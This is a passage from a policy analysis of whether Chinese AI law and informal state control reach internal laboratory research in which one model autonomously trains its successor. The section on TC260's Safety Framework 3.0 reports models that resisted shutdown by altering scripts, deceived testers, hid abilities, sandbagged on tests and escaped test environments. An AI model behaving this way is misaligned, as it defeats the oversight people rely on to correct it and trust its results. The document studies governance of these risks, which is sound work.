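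The boundary matters more because advanced AI interests the state as well as companies. Asia Society points out that the know-how often has both military and civilian uses, and The Strategist agrees with a Reuters report that China's leaders now treat the most advanced AI as a critical national asset. One option Hogue-Spears lists for a future Chinese model of Mythos's class is to keep the full system inside government and give the public a reduced version.

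These points suggest that a strict rule for companies might only change where the most dangerous work happens. Companies would file reports and pass inspections while a state laboratory trained successor models under rules that outsiders cannot read. Other governments might then overestimate how much the rule had achieved.

The main objection to the state-programme view is that the Chinese state may not be running such a programme. In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian examined more than 6,000 filing records for generative AI models, up to November 2025, and found uncoordinated competition rather than a centrally planned race to AGI. This is good evidence about the commercial sector but weaker evidence against the state-programme view, because the records cover public-facing models and would not include a secret military one.

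### Which views fit together

The gap and release views conflict most directly, but even they agree on what the law excludes. Someone could also think the exclusion was sensible in 2023, when the worry was what chatbots would tell the public, but became a gap once AI systems began to do research.

The release and state-reach views are easy to combine, as Hogue-Spears shows. If officials can intervene in a laboratory whenever they want, they lose little by having a narrow written rule. The gap view is compatible with a moderate version of the state-reach view, in which officials have great power over companies but no regular way of learning about a private training project. It is incompatible with the strongest version, in which officials effectively control a laboratory at every stage, because that control would leave no gap, whatever the text of the Measures.

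The state-programme view is compatible with any of the others, since it concerns different laboratories. It conflicts only with the belief that a rule for companies would be enough. Even on this view, extending the rules to private research would be worthwhile if companies train some of the most capable models, as they clearly do in China's commercial market.

### Four questions on which they part

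| Question | "Yes" favours | "No" favours |
|---|---|---|
| Do other written rules reach research inside companies? | State-reach view | Gap view |
| Does informal state control do the work of law? | State-reach view | Gap view |
| Are state and military bodies exempt, and do they train frontier models? | State-programme view, if both are true | A focus on companies, as in the other three views |
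| Is automated AI research already under way in the excluded area? | Gap view | Release view, for the time being |

A written rule would support the state-reach view only if it bound a company before any service existed and also dealt with the AI system's part in the training. The Personal Information Protection Law, for example, meets only the first condition. A rule that required only a committee inside the company to approve a project would fall in between, because the research would be subject to review but the authorities might still not know about it.

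Informal control would substitute for law if laboratories trained models differently because officials wanted them to, and if officials knew enough about unreleased models to notice disobedience. Delayed launches and blocked takeovers show that officials can make companies comply, but not that they know what happens in a training run. The strongest evidence for the state-reach view would be a case in which officials halted or changed a project that nobody outside the company had seen. A lack of published cases would count only slightly against it, because private instructions seldom leave a public record.

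For state and military bodies, it matters both whether they are exempt and whether they train frontier models. An exempt laboratory that only adapts other people's models is much less of a problem than one that trains its own at the frontier. If a state laboratory trains frontier models but has to follow the civilian rules, the solution is to improve those rules. Companies that do research for the military are harder to classify, because the same staff and chips might serve both military and civilian work.

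The answer about automated research is the one most likely to change without any change in the law. Researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and other Chinese institutions published a five-stage road map for self-improving AI in September 2026, according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*, but a road map does not show what laboratories are doing now. The strongest support for the gap view would be evidence that an unreleased model in a Chinese laboratory is already training its successor autonomously. If people still choose the experiments and approve each run, the exclusion mostly protects ordinary research, as its defenders intended.

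## Whether other written rules reach research inside companies

China has binding rules that cover AI research even when it is not part of a public service. Its measures on ethics review apply to research and development itself, so they can cover a company or institute while its model is still experimental. But a committee inside the organisation does most of the reviewing, and the authorities learn about only some of the projects. The other written rules do less to control this research, because they place duties on the state, deal only with data, or give guidance that a laboratory can lawfully ignore.

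### The ethics review measures of 2023 and 2026

The general rules on ethics review came before the AI-specific ones. According to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026), a policy document of 2022 set the overall design, and the Measures for the Ethical Review of Science and Technology (Trial) followed in 2023. The 2023 measures make each institution primarily responsible for reviewing its own research. Some projects also need an expert review, in which outside specialists check the institution's decision. An explainer in China Electronics News lists three kinds of AI project that need one:

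- the development of human-machine systems that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health;
- the development of models, applications and systems that can mobilise public opinion or guide social consciousness;
- the development of highly autonomous decision systems for settings with risks to safety or personal health.

In 2026, ten government departments and scientific bodies added measures specifically for AI, the *人工智能科技伦理审查与服务办法（试行）* (2026), or Measures for the Ethics Review and Services of AI Science and Technology (the AI Ethics Measures). The final text is dated 20 March 2026 and took effect that day. The industry ministry publicised it in early April, so some reports date it 2 or 3 April. According to GMT8 Press' *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other departments* (2026), the ten include the CAC, the science ministry, the state planning agency and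 the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which is a large research organisation.

Article 2 of the AI Ethics Measures covers AI research, technology development and similar activities in China that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. It applies even when there is no service or users. The research exclusion in the Generative AI Measures applies only to those Measures, so it does not exempt research from Article 2.

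Some leading Chinese experts, including legal scholars and staff of Alibaba and DeepSeek, wrote in *Science* that Chinese regulation focuses on service providers and exempts scientific research, according to a summary in Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China. That is a fair description of the CAC's rules, but the ethics measures are a clear exception.

It is less clear how strongly the AI Ethics Measures bind. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) calls them a "trial guideline" in English, and the departments issued them by notice, which is less formal than the signed order used for a departmental rule. But most of the text consists of duties. The measures set no fines of their own, and Article 32 refers violations to the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress.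 If a laboratory skipped a review but handled its data and networks lawfully, the law on scientific progress would be the most natural basis for punishing it.

### What a laboratory has to do

Suppose again that a laboratory wants its model A to choose the data for a new model B, design the experiments and run the training. If the project may pose one of the risks in Article 2, its leader has to apply to the laboratory's own ethics committee. A laboratory without a competent committee can use an outside service centre.

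The application describes the project's purpose, staff, funding, algorithms, data sources, testing methods and expected products. It also includes an assessment of the ethical risks, a plan for monitoring and containing them, and a signed commitment to follow the rules on ethics and research integrity. The committee must include experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law, and at least five members must attend a full review. The committee normally has 30 days to approve the project, ask for changes or reject it.

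Article 15 tells the committee what to examine. Several of its questions would be useful for successor training:

- Are the criteria for selecting training data reasonable?
- Can users control, guide and intervene in the basic operation of the system?
- Is there a plan for continuous monitoring and for emergencies?
- Do logs record enough about the data, algorithms and models to trace each stage?

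A careful committee could use these questions to find out who can stop A and whether anyone can reconstruct how it trained B. But Article 15 does not address whether an AI system may test or approve its own successor, and it sets no limit on a model's abilities, so a committee satisfied with the logs and the emergency plan could let the project go ahead.

After approval, the project leader must report changes in risk, and the committee must check the project again, generally within 12 months. The committee can suspend or end the work if necessary, which is a stronger power over internal research than any in the three CAC rules, though its members may work for the laboratory. The measures require an organisation to take steps to protect the committee's independence, but they do not require most members to come from outside.

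A yearly check is also slow compared with the research. If A trains B between January and March, and B then starts to design C, a committee that approved the project in January might not look at it again until the following January. The laboratory would have to report earlier if C changed the risk. It might instead describe C as a small modification of the approved plan, which two committee members can review under a simplified procedure. That procedure applies only if the modification does not worsen the balance of risk and benefit, which would be hard to claim honestly if B was a much better AI researcher than A.

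### When the authorities hear about a project

Expert review gives the authorities more information. Once the committee has approved a listed project, the organisation must apply for a second opinion. Enterprises owned by the central government, and universities and institutes directly under central bodies, apply to the responsible ministry, while other organisations apply to the provincial authorities. A panel of experts then has 30 days to judge whether the committee's decision was lawful and reasonable. After that, the committee must generally check the project at least every six months.

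The organisation must also enter listed projects in a national registration platform and report on their progress. For research outside the list, the measures require it to register its ethics committee and submit the committee's annual report, but not to register each project. An official might therefore know that a laboratory has an ethics committee without knowing that an AI system is training models there.

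Article 26 contains an exception that could matter for companies with public chatbots. Projects can skip expert review if they are already subject to registration, filing or approval under the rules for deep synthesis, recommendation algorithms or generative AI services, and those checks cover ethics. This avoids duplicate work, but if a company can rely on a filing that it will make only when B is ready for release, no outside expert has to examine the project while A is training B. The exception should not help a laboratory that will never offer B to the public, because such a model needs no filing. A listed project to build a model for internal use could therefore face an outside check earlier than one to build a model for release.

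### Whether successor training needs a review

A project needs an ordinary committee review if it poses even a possible risk of the kind in Article 2. Letting an AI system train its successor autonomously plausibly does, since a system that escaped control could threaten public order or people's lives. But the measures do not mention AI systems that train other AI systems, and the laboratory is the first to judge whether its own project is risky enough to need review.

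Expert review is harder to trigger. Model A is highly autonomous and makes decisions, so it partly fits the entry on highly autonomous decision systems. But that entry seems to have been written for uses such as driving or medicine, and Model A runs in a computing cluster, where there are no passengers or patients. An official could reply that the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and that training a very powerful model creates a security risk wherever it happens. This reading is possible, but a laboratory could reasonably dispute it.

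The entry on models that can shape public opinion might cover the project more easily. If B is a general-purpose model intended to become a chatbot, its development probably falls under this entry whether people or an AI system run the training. The reviewers would then be assessing the project for B's possible influence on the public, not for A's control over the research. They might still notice A's control, since the application has to describe the staff and methods.

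The industry and science ministries can change the list as needed under Article 21, so they could add autonomous successor training without a new statute. So far, officials have focused mainly on more familiar problems. When the industry ministry launched a pilot programme for ethics review in May 2026, Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) gave algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence as examples of the risks that prompted it. The programme started in provinces with national AI pilot zones and aimed to find practical ways to carry out the reviews, which suggests that many of the necessary institutions were still new.

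### The Cybersecurity Law and the data laws

The AI clause of the Cybersecurity Law has a much higher legal rank than the ethics measures but requires much less of laboratories. The legislature added it as Article 20 in October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It provides for state support of AI research, data and computing power, and for oversight that includes risk monitoring. AI Safety in China notes that the clause is in the chapter on support and promotion, which describes what the state will do, and that it creates no new binding obligations for developers.

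Article 20 therefore covers research by promising to promote it. Training a successor model would not trigger any duty under Article 20. The clause's practical value is that a ministry could cite it when writing a more detailed rule on risk monitoring.

The rest of the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law impose duties on organisations. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), an overview from the law firm Han Kun, treats the three statutes as the basic framework within which regulators wrote the AI rules.

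The Personal Information Protection Law covers the collection, storage and use of personal information, and has no general exemption for company research. If A selects web pages or chat logs that identify people, the laboratory needs those people's consent or another legal ground, even if only three engineers will ever use B. The Data Security Law covers data more broadly and adds duties for "important data", whose misuse could harm national security or the public interest. An organisation that handles important data must regularly assess the risks and report the results to the authorities.

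These laws could stop a training run that used unlawful data, and a data inspection might reveal some of what A was doing. But the duties would be the same if a person had selected the data. They also matter less if A writes most of B's training material and that material contains no personal information. A laboratory could then comply with the data laws while handing every research decision to A.

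### Safety Framework 3.0

The document that deals most directly with self-improving AI, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), is not binding. TC260 released it on 14 September 2026, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). In the preface, TC260 states that AI already shows a self-accelerating tendency, with models and algorithms learning, optimising and recursively improving themselves. It calls for vigilance over whether the speed and direction of this progress could exceed what people can predict and control.

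The principles that follow leave room for rapid development. TC260 calls innovation the first priority and risk prevention the starting point and goal of governance. It recommends prompt action against threats to national security or human survival, more research into shared rules for catastrophic risks, and systems for monitoring, warning and emergency response. It also says AI must always remain under human control. Neither the preface nor the principles set a capability level at which a laboratory should stop training.

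The list of risks is more specific, and several could arise when one model trains another. A model may take permissions or resources without authorisation, deceive testers or hide its abilities. TC260 cites industry reports of models that altered or disabled shutdown scripts, and of models that deliberately performed worse when they recognised a test. If A behaved like this while testing B, the laboratory could approve B based on false results.

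TC260 also warns about synthetic data, meaning data generated by a model. Poorly controlled synthetic data can accumulate errors and bias and make later models worse. It may also let someone work out the original data, so a laboratory cannot assume that using it removes every privacy risk. Another entry covers attackers who exploit faults in the computing infrastructure to hijack training tasks or steal weights.

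Section 5.1 of the framework gives safety guidelines for researching and developing models and algorithms. Separate guidelines cover building, operating and using AI applications, so the advice to developers applies even when there is no public service. In The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, the technology analyst Poe Zhao explains that the framework recommends that developers validate safety during training. Validation during training is closer to what the gap view calls for than a check at release.

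A request in a guidance document does not give an inspector the power to enter a laboratory. Zhao says the framework gives independent evaluators no legally enforceable right to continuing access to training. China's foreign ministry described the framework's contents as recommendations, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

The framework's risk grading might also underrate the dangers of private research. TC260 proposes to grade risks by factors that include where an AI system is applied, how intelligent it is and how widely it is used. Model A might score high on intelligence, but a laboratory could argue that the scale is tiny because only a few researchers use it. The number of users is a poor measure of danger when a system can start thousands of experiments or pass its faults to every later model.

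### How the framework changed from 2024 to 2026

TC260's framework has had a section for model developers since version 1.0 of September 2024, so direct guidance on development is not new in version 3.0. An English text of version 1.0 is available in *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) from SESEC, a European standards project in China. The larger change in version 3.0 is in how TC260 describes the danger.

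| Version | Treatment of loss of control |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2024) | Future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power |
| 2.0 (September 2025) | A sudden leap in intelligence might come first; preventing loss of control becomes a principle |
| 3.0 (September 2026) | Recursive self-improvement is already a visible tendency; reported cases include resisting shutdown and deceiving testers |

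The Straits Times also reported that an expert commentary on the CAC's website linked the new principle in version 2.0 to risks that threaten human survival. Version 2.0 also focused more on open models. TC260 warned that these models would make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. The Carnegie Endowment found the proposed countermeasures unsatisfying, as they amounted to better assessment of how security flaws spread from foundation and open-source models.

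The framework gained no legal force as its warnings grew. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* interpreted version 2.0 as a way for the CAC to keep its influence through TC260 while in no hurry to issue new binding rules. Version 3.0 fits the same pattern. It could still shape later standards and inspections, so companies have reason to study it.

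Senior political attention has continued to grow. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) describes a November 2026 article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, which warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. The *Qiushi* article did not call for a slowdown, and some readers took it as the journal's own view. It makes a future rule more plausible but adds no duty for laboratories today.

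TC260's practice guidelines on emergency response, published in September 2025, have a similar limit. They divide AI incidents into harmful content, data problems and cyberattacks, and recommend steps such as suspending a service and informing regulators. According to AI Safety in China, the guidelines focus on service providers and do not mention loss of control. If an unreleased model broke out of its test environment, general cybersecurity rules might require a report, but these guidelines would not clearly cover the incident.

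### The agent policy and the planned mandatory standard

AI agents are systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks, often using software tools. An AI system that runs experiments for its developer fits this definition, so rules for agents could apply to successor training even if they were not written for it.

The CAC, the state planning agency and the industry ministry issued a joint policy on agents in May 2026. According to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*, the policy names "operational loss of control" as a risk and calls on developers to improve their ability to detect, interrupt, block and recover from improper behaviour. It also calls on them to protect agents against poisoned data, manipulated algorithms and security flaws. Under the policy, users should know about an agent's autonomous decisions and keep final authority over them.

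Applied to a laboratory, that last point would require the researchers who use A to keep the final decision on whether it may train B, scale it up or start work on C. This would prevent a fully autonomous chain of successors, although a researcher could comply by approving A's proposals without reading them closely. None of the other instruments comes as close to requiring a human decision between one model and the next.

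It is uncertain whether the policy applies this way. The word "users" fits the customers of a commercial agent more naturally than the staff who built it, and it is unclear from the published summaries whether internal agents are included. The policy's legal force is also unclear. Reuters, in a report carried by The Straits Times, calls the document guidelines but describes some of its contents as requirements. Joint policy documents usually direct officials and signal what companies should expect, and do not normally create penalties of their own. It would be risky to treat this one as a binding limit on research.

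TC260 is working on more detailed guidance. In July 2026 it issued a practice guide on deploying and using agents securely, and on 18 September it opened a consultation on a guide to developing agent systems. The Indian Express notes that neither is a final mandatory standard. The development guide is more relevant here because a laboratory could follow it before an agent has any outside users.

An earlier TC260 report on agents proposed eight new standards on matters such as security testing and cooperation between agents. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* explains that the report concentrated on near-term problems such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread between systems. The report also recommended limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene. Those measures would be useful in a laboratory, though they were not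 designed specifically for successor training.

Outlook India reported in September 2026 that China had also started drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, said it would be the world's first. A final standard would be binding, unlike the practice guides, but the draft imposes no duties.

Whether the standard applies to internal research will depend on its scope clause. If it covers every agent that an organisation develops or runs, a laboratory might have to build in controls before A can start a training job. If it covers only agents placed on the market or offered to users, it would exclude A for the same reason the Generative AI Measures do. Officials may be interested in the period before release. On 1 September, the CAC official Wang Lihong called for particular vigilance over frontier models that bypass test environments and attack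 real systems. Such an attack can happen while a model is still under evaluation, but her remark does not establish what the standard will cover.

None of these plans includes permanent outside monitors in AI companies. CNA describes the Chinese approach as a combination of duties on developers, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing. Outside testers can learn what B can do on the day they test it, but they are less likely to learn how much of B's training A controlled unless they can also examine the laboratory's logs.

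### The export controls of October 2026

At the end of October 2026, AI Safety in China reported on new Chinese export controls for AI and concluded that they did not mean the end of open-weight models. Unlike the other instruments, export controls apply to transfers to other countries or foreign parties, so they might affect a laboratory that sends weights abroad, shares a training method with a foreign partner or carries out joint research.

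It is unclear how far the October controls apply to research exchanges of this kind. Training B from A on the laboratory's own computers in China would not normally be an export, however autonomous the process. The controls might limit who outside China can obtain the result, but that is separate from whether people remain in charge of the training.

### The instruments side by side

| Instrument | Covers research? | Binding? | What must a laboratory do? | Would autonomous successor training trigger it? |
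|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics review measures, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Review risky projects; get an expert review for listed ones | Probably an ordinary review; expert review uncertain |
| AI Ethics Measures, 2026 | Yes | Yes, but with no fines of their own | Apply to a committee, keep risks under review, register listed projects | The same; no specific mention |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 | Yes, as something to support | Yes, on the state | Nothing new | No |
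| Data Security Law and Personal Information Protection Law | Yes, if the data fall under them | Yes | Handle the data lawfully; assess and report risks to important data | Only through the data |
| Safety Framework 3.0 | Yes | No | Nothing by law; it recommends safety validation during training | It names recursive self-improvement as a concern, but creates no legal duty |
| Agent policy, May 2026 | Unclear for internal agents | Legal force unclear | Improve control over agents and leave final decisions to users | Possibly, if staff count as users |
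| TC260 practice guides on agents | The development guide, still a draft, would | No | Nothing by law | No legal duty |
| Mandatory agent safety standard | Depends on the final scope | Not yet; still a draft in September 2026 | Nothing yet | Depends on the final scope |
| AI export controls, October 2026 | Unclear; possibly research shared abroad | Yes, within their scope | Follow the controls when exporting covered items | Not from training inside China alone |

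## Whether informal state control does the work of law

Under the ethics review measures, a committee appointed by the laboratory decides on most internal AI research, and officials may never hear of a project. On the state-reach view, this matters little because officials can make a company do what they want without a specific rule. Recent events support much of that claim. Officials have undone a completed takeover, sent staff into laboratories and required researchers to ask permission before travelling. But in the published cases, they were worried about money, data, content or the loss of technology abroad. There is no known public case in which they acted because of how a company trained a model or used it internally.

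### The channels of control

Party organisations are the Communist Party's most direct link to a private company. The Party's constitution calls for one wherever at least three full members work, and the Company Law requires companies to provide the conditions for its activities. If the organisation's members include senior engineers, they will know about an unreleased model long before a regulator does. It is unclear whether they would report on it or object to how it was trained, and there is no known public case of either.

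Government-linked investors took part in more than 140 Chinese AI deals in 2025, up from fewer than 10 annually before 2018, according to figures from the data company PitchBook cited in *Tiongkok Perkuat Kendali Modal Negara atas DeepSeek dan Startup AI* (2026), an Indonesian newspaper report. Powerful state-backed institutions joined a DeepSeek funding round of nearly $16 billion, The Information reported in *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*.

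A shareholder can ask what a company is building, but a stake does not by itself let the shareholder give orders. *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, strengthened his control by leading the company's June 2026 funding round himself. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a collection of Asia Society observations from July's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, describes central and local governments seeking equity in start-ups. Firms that plan to expand overseas often resist, because state ownership can hurt them there.

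Officials also give guidance in private, as they did in the mid-2026 talks about restricting foreign access to the best Chinese models. Companies try to anticipate this guidance. A Carnegie Endowment history of Chinese AI policy suggests that developers once had fairly wide latitude over frontier safety and may now hesitate to depart from the Party's implicit norms. That could make a laboratory more or less careful, depending on what it thinks the norms are. Guidance can also soften a rule. Kristy Loke, a contributor to the Asia Society collection, notes that the State Council told regulators, in a message accompanying the Generative AI Measures, to act narrowly and avoid deterring good-faith innovation.

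The state's influence over computing power gives it only limited control over training. It has some influence over the supply of chips. Paul Triolo, another contributor, expects the government to help allocate new chipmaking capacity in Shanghai, and Donald Trump has claimed that Beijing refused to let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's H200 chips, according to ACS's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*. But frontier training still relies largely on advanced foreign chips that Chinese laboratories reach through partners outside China, according to Graylin and colleagues, and Chinese officials cannot enter those data centres at will. Even in China, the operator of a computing centre might see that a job had used 5,000 chips for a month without knowing whether a person or an AI system had designed it.

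Controls on staff are unusually direct. According to reports described in the Carnegie Endowment history, authorities in Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, screened investors before they could meet the company's leaders and told headhunters to stop recruiting its employees. Some employees reportedly handed over their passports because they could access information that might count as state secrets.

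By May 2026, leading AI staff at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to go abroad, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Agencies chose people for their importance to the country as well as their rank. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a September Bloomberg report, says some executives' spouses and children needed approval too. Part of this practice now has a written basis, since travel rules issued on 15 September include exit bans on people whom the authorities consider a danger to industrial or technological security, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

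### Three interventions

The state's best-known demonstration of power over technology companies began before any of the CAC's three algorithm and AI rules took effect. In November 2020, regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's payments affiliate, at the last minute. In April 2021, the competition regulator fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices. That July, the CAC opened a cybersecurity investigation into the ride-hailing company Didi just after it listed in the United States. The Carnegie Endowment history describes these cases as part of a wider campaign in which state bodies also took seats on some company boards.

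A more recent case is Manus, a company that started in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. That December, Meta announced that it was buying Manus for about $2 billion. Several Chinese agencies began examining the deal in January 2026, and in March the authorities barred two of the founders from leaving the country, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. CGTN's *China blocks foreign acquisition of Manus, orders transaction cancellation* (2026) reported that on 27 April the state planning agency's office for reviewing foreign investment prohibited the purchase and told the parties to cancel it.

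Meta said the deal "complied fully with applicable law", according to NPR's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). But by August Meta was set to unwind the purchase completely, and Manus told users it was returning to independent operation, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026).

The planning agency did not need an AI rule for its Manus decision. It used general measures on foreign investment that had been in effect since 2021 (Zhou, 2026, *The Meta-Manus deal*). Such control is therefore only partly informal. Officials often have a legal basis, but it is broad enough to leave them a great deal of discretion, and they need not explain their decisions at length. The law firm Withers called the Manus decision a "one-liner announcement".

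Other companies had to infer from the Manus case what they could still do. They got some guidance from *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition is not a prohibition*, a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, which argued that AI companies could still go abroad. Officials also reportedly told Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance to obtain approval before accepting American capital, according to IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal*. The Next Web's *China formalises tougher outbound-investment rules after the Meta-Manus blockade* explains that later rules made the reasoning in the Manus case general policy by claiming jurisdiction over deals based on where a technology was developed.

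The CAC began investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot in September 2026, according to people cited in The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*. The investigations followed a report Anthropic published on 10 September about the misuse of its Claude models by seven Chinese developers. Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek and Moonshot had routed live customer conversations, some containing sensitive information, through Claude and had used its answers as training data.

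Beijing sent officials to the offices of DeepSeek and Moonshot AI to interview senior executives and staff, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI face Beijing's probe over potential data leaks*. Beijing reportedly feared that military, police and corporate information had reached the United States in breach of data security law. The article mentions no penalty.

### What officials used the control for

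In all these cases, officials acted for reasons other than the safety of training. They fined Alibaba over competition and investigated Didi over cybersecurity. With Manus, they wanted to keep technology and skilled people from going to an American company. The travel restrictions have much the same purpose.

The investigation of DeepSeek and Moonshot came closest to examining how a model was trained. If Anthropic's allegation is right, the two companies were using one AI system's output to train another, and an inspector worried about that could have asked who selected the material and what the new models learned from it. But the reported concern was data that had left China. The choice of companies fits this. *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) points out that the investigation did not focus on Alibaba, although Anthropic had described a larger campaign there.

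The mid-2026 talks also covered unreleased models, so the research exclusion does not stop the authorities from discussing such models with a company. But those talks were about whether foreigners should have access.

When the CAC does examine models themselves, it looks mainly at their outputs. Its specialist teams have audited companies, focusing strongly on how their models answer politically sensitive questions, according to the Carnegie Endowment history. In the Asia Society collection, Alvin Wang Graylin reports that people close to the regulators told him "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. He found that the authorities paid much less attention to catastrophic misuse or to AI systems escaping human control.

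Officials may have given companies private instructions about training, but such instructions are less likely to be common given what laboratories told Graylin. He reports that developers generally treat safety as compliance with government rules, and that loss of control is largely absent from their priorities. If officials had been pressing them on that risk, compliance-minded companies would presumably have made it a priority.

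This is fairly weak evidence. Graylin was reporting conversations at a conference, many with people he does not name, and a Chinese engineer might not tell an American visitor about confidential instructions. His account also dates from July, two months before TC260 wrote about recursive self-improvement in Safety Framework 3.0. Official priorities may be changing faster than company practice.

### What companies do without an order

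Informal control would matter less if Chinese developers already limited risky internal work themselves. In December 2024, sixteen Chinese companies made voluntary safety commitments, according to the Carnegie Endowment history. The history finds substantial similarities with the commitments AI developers from several countries made at the Seoul summit that May.

The Seoul commitments call for risk assessments before a model is deployed and, as appropriate, before and during training. The general similarity between these and the Chinese companies' commitments does not show that the Chinese companies promised the same thing, or that they were thinking of AI systems used only by their developers. The commitments are also voluntary, so a company could break them without breaking the law.

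Evidence of what companies have done since then is mixed. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports a Concordia AI finding that only five of ten leading Chinese developers published safety evaluation results with any release during a one-year period. A developer needed to publish results for only one release to be counted. The other five may have tested their models and kept the results private. But because the finding covers only releases, it would provide little evidence about internal models even if all ten had published.

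Thorbecke also cites Concordia's figure that the monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by roughly 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026. The papers are better evidence of expertise than of practice, because a laboratory's researchers can publish good work on loss of control while its product teams ignore it.

Triolo is more optimistic than Graylin. He believes Chinese thinking on safety evolved considerably in the year before the conference, and he describes work at the Shanghai AI Laboratory on testing models and agents throughout their development. Such tests could detect some of the dangers of successor training, if developers allowed them. The companies Graylin spoke to complained that existing rules were already burdensome. Several also argued that American chip restrictions harm safety, because a laboratory short of computing power is more likely to cut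 corners. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but if they are right, extra tests on a model with no customers would be easy to skip.

### Intervening and knowing

The evidence strongly supports one half of the state-reach view, that a Chinese company would very probably stop a training project if the authorities told it to. Even Meta, a foreign company, had to undo a purchase it had already completed, and a laboratory whose staff, offices and funding are mostly in China has much less bargaining power than Meta.

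There is much less evidence that officials know what happens inside laboratories. An agency has to find out who does the important work to decide which engineers need permission to travel, and officials could hardly discuss unreleased models without knowing that companies had them. State investors and Party members on the staff may pass on more. But officials could know that DeepSeek has an unreleased model and who its best engineers are without knowing whether that model now chooses the experiments used to develop the next one.

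The timing of the interventions also suggests that the authorities have a limited view of what companies do. They intervened only after Manus had moved to Singapore and agreed to its sale, although both were much easier to notice than a change in who runs a company's experiments. The CAC investigated DeepSeek and Moonshot only after an American competitor had published its accusations. It may already have had suspicions, but it still had to send people to ask what had happened.

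China also lacks a public body clearly responsible for inspecting AI developers' internal work. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* that the China AI Safety and Development Association, the counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, mainly represents the country abroad and did not appear set up to test domestic frontier models. Some of its member institutions run their own evaluations, though Singer and colleagues thought the quality of these was sometimes unclear. Triolo considers the Shanghai AI Laboratory perhaps the most capable evaluator in the country, but sees little public evidence that it can demand access to a company's model before deployment.

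Local officials may not want to scrutinize AI laboratories closely. According to Graylin, China's leaders judge regional officials on jobs, business and tax growth, innovation and social stability. A successful AI company helps with at least three of these. A city government that reported a worrying training project to Beijing might lose one of its best companies and would get little credit for preventing an accident.

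A company that does not know what officials can see may obey them everywhere for fear of punishment, as many do on political content. This works for political content because developers know which answers are unacceptable. They have had no comparably clear signal about whether one model may train the next, and several of the signals they do get, such as pressure to catch up with American companies, favour automating research as fast as possible.

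## Whether state laboratories and military research are outside the rules

Most Chinese state bodies that work on AI have to follow civilian rules. Universities and public research institutes are in much the same legal position as companies, and government departments have extra guidelines. The armed forces are the exception, because the Central Military Commission makes their regulations under a separate procedure. Public procurement records suggest that the armed forces mainly adapt civilian models, but these records leave out classified work.

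### Civilian state laboratories and universities

State ownership does not exempt a laboratory from the three CAC rules. The research exclusion in the Generative AI Measures lists education and research institutions alongside enterprises, so a university can train models privately on the same terms as a company. If it opens a chatbot to the public, it has the same duties as a company. The AI Ethics Measures can apply to its research in either case. The same is true of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed institute that has published work on self-improving AI.

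The Cybersecurity Law also covers state laboratories. Article 2 applies the law to building, operating, maintaining and using networks in China, according to a Japanese translation by JETRO, Japan's trade promotion agency. In the English translation by CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, Article 76 defines a network broadly, as a system of computers and related equipment that collects, stores, transmits, exchanges and processes information. A computing cluster where one model trains another fits that definition even if nobody outside the laboratory can connect to it.

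The State Council's *网络数据安全管理条例* (2024), the national regulations on network data security, are similarly broad. They have applied to network data processing in China since January 2025, and their scope clause does not exclude public institutions. Like the other data rules, they might require a university to guard B's training data more carefully, but they would not stop A from running the training.

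Under Article 78 of the Cybersecurity Law, a civilian network that handles state secrets has to meet secrecy requirements as well as the ordinary ones. A state laboratory therefore cannot escape the law by classifying a project, though outsiders would then find it much harder to learn whether it had complied.

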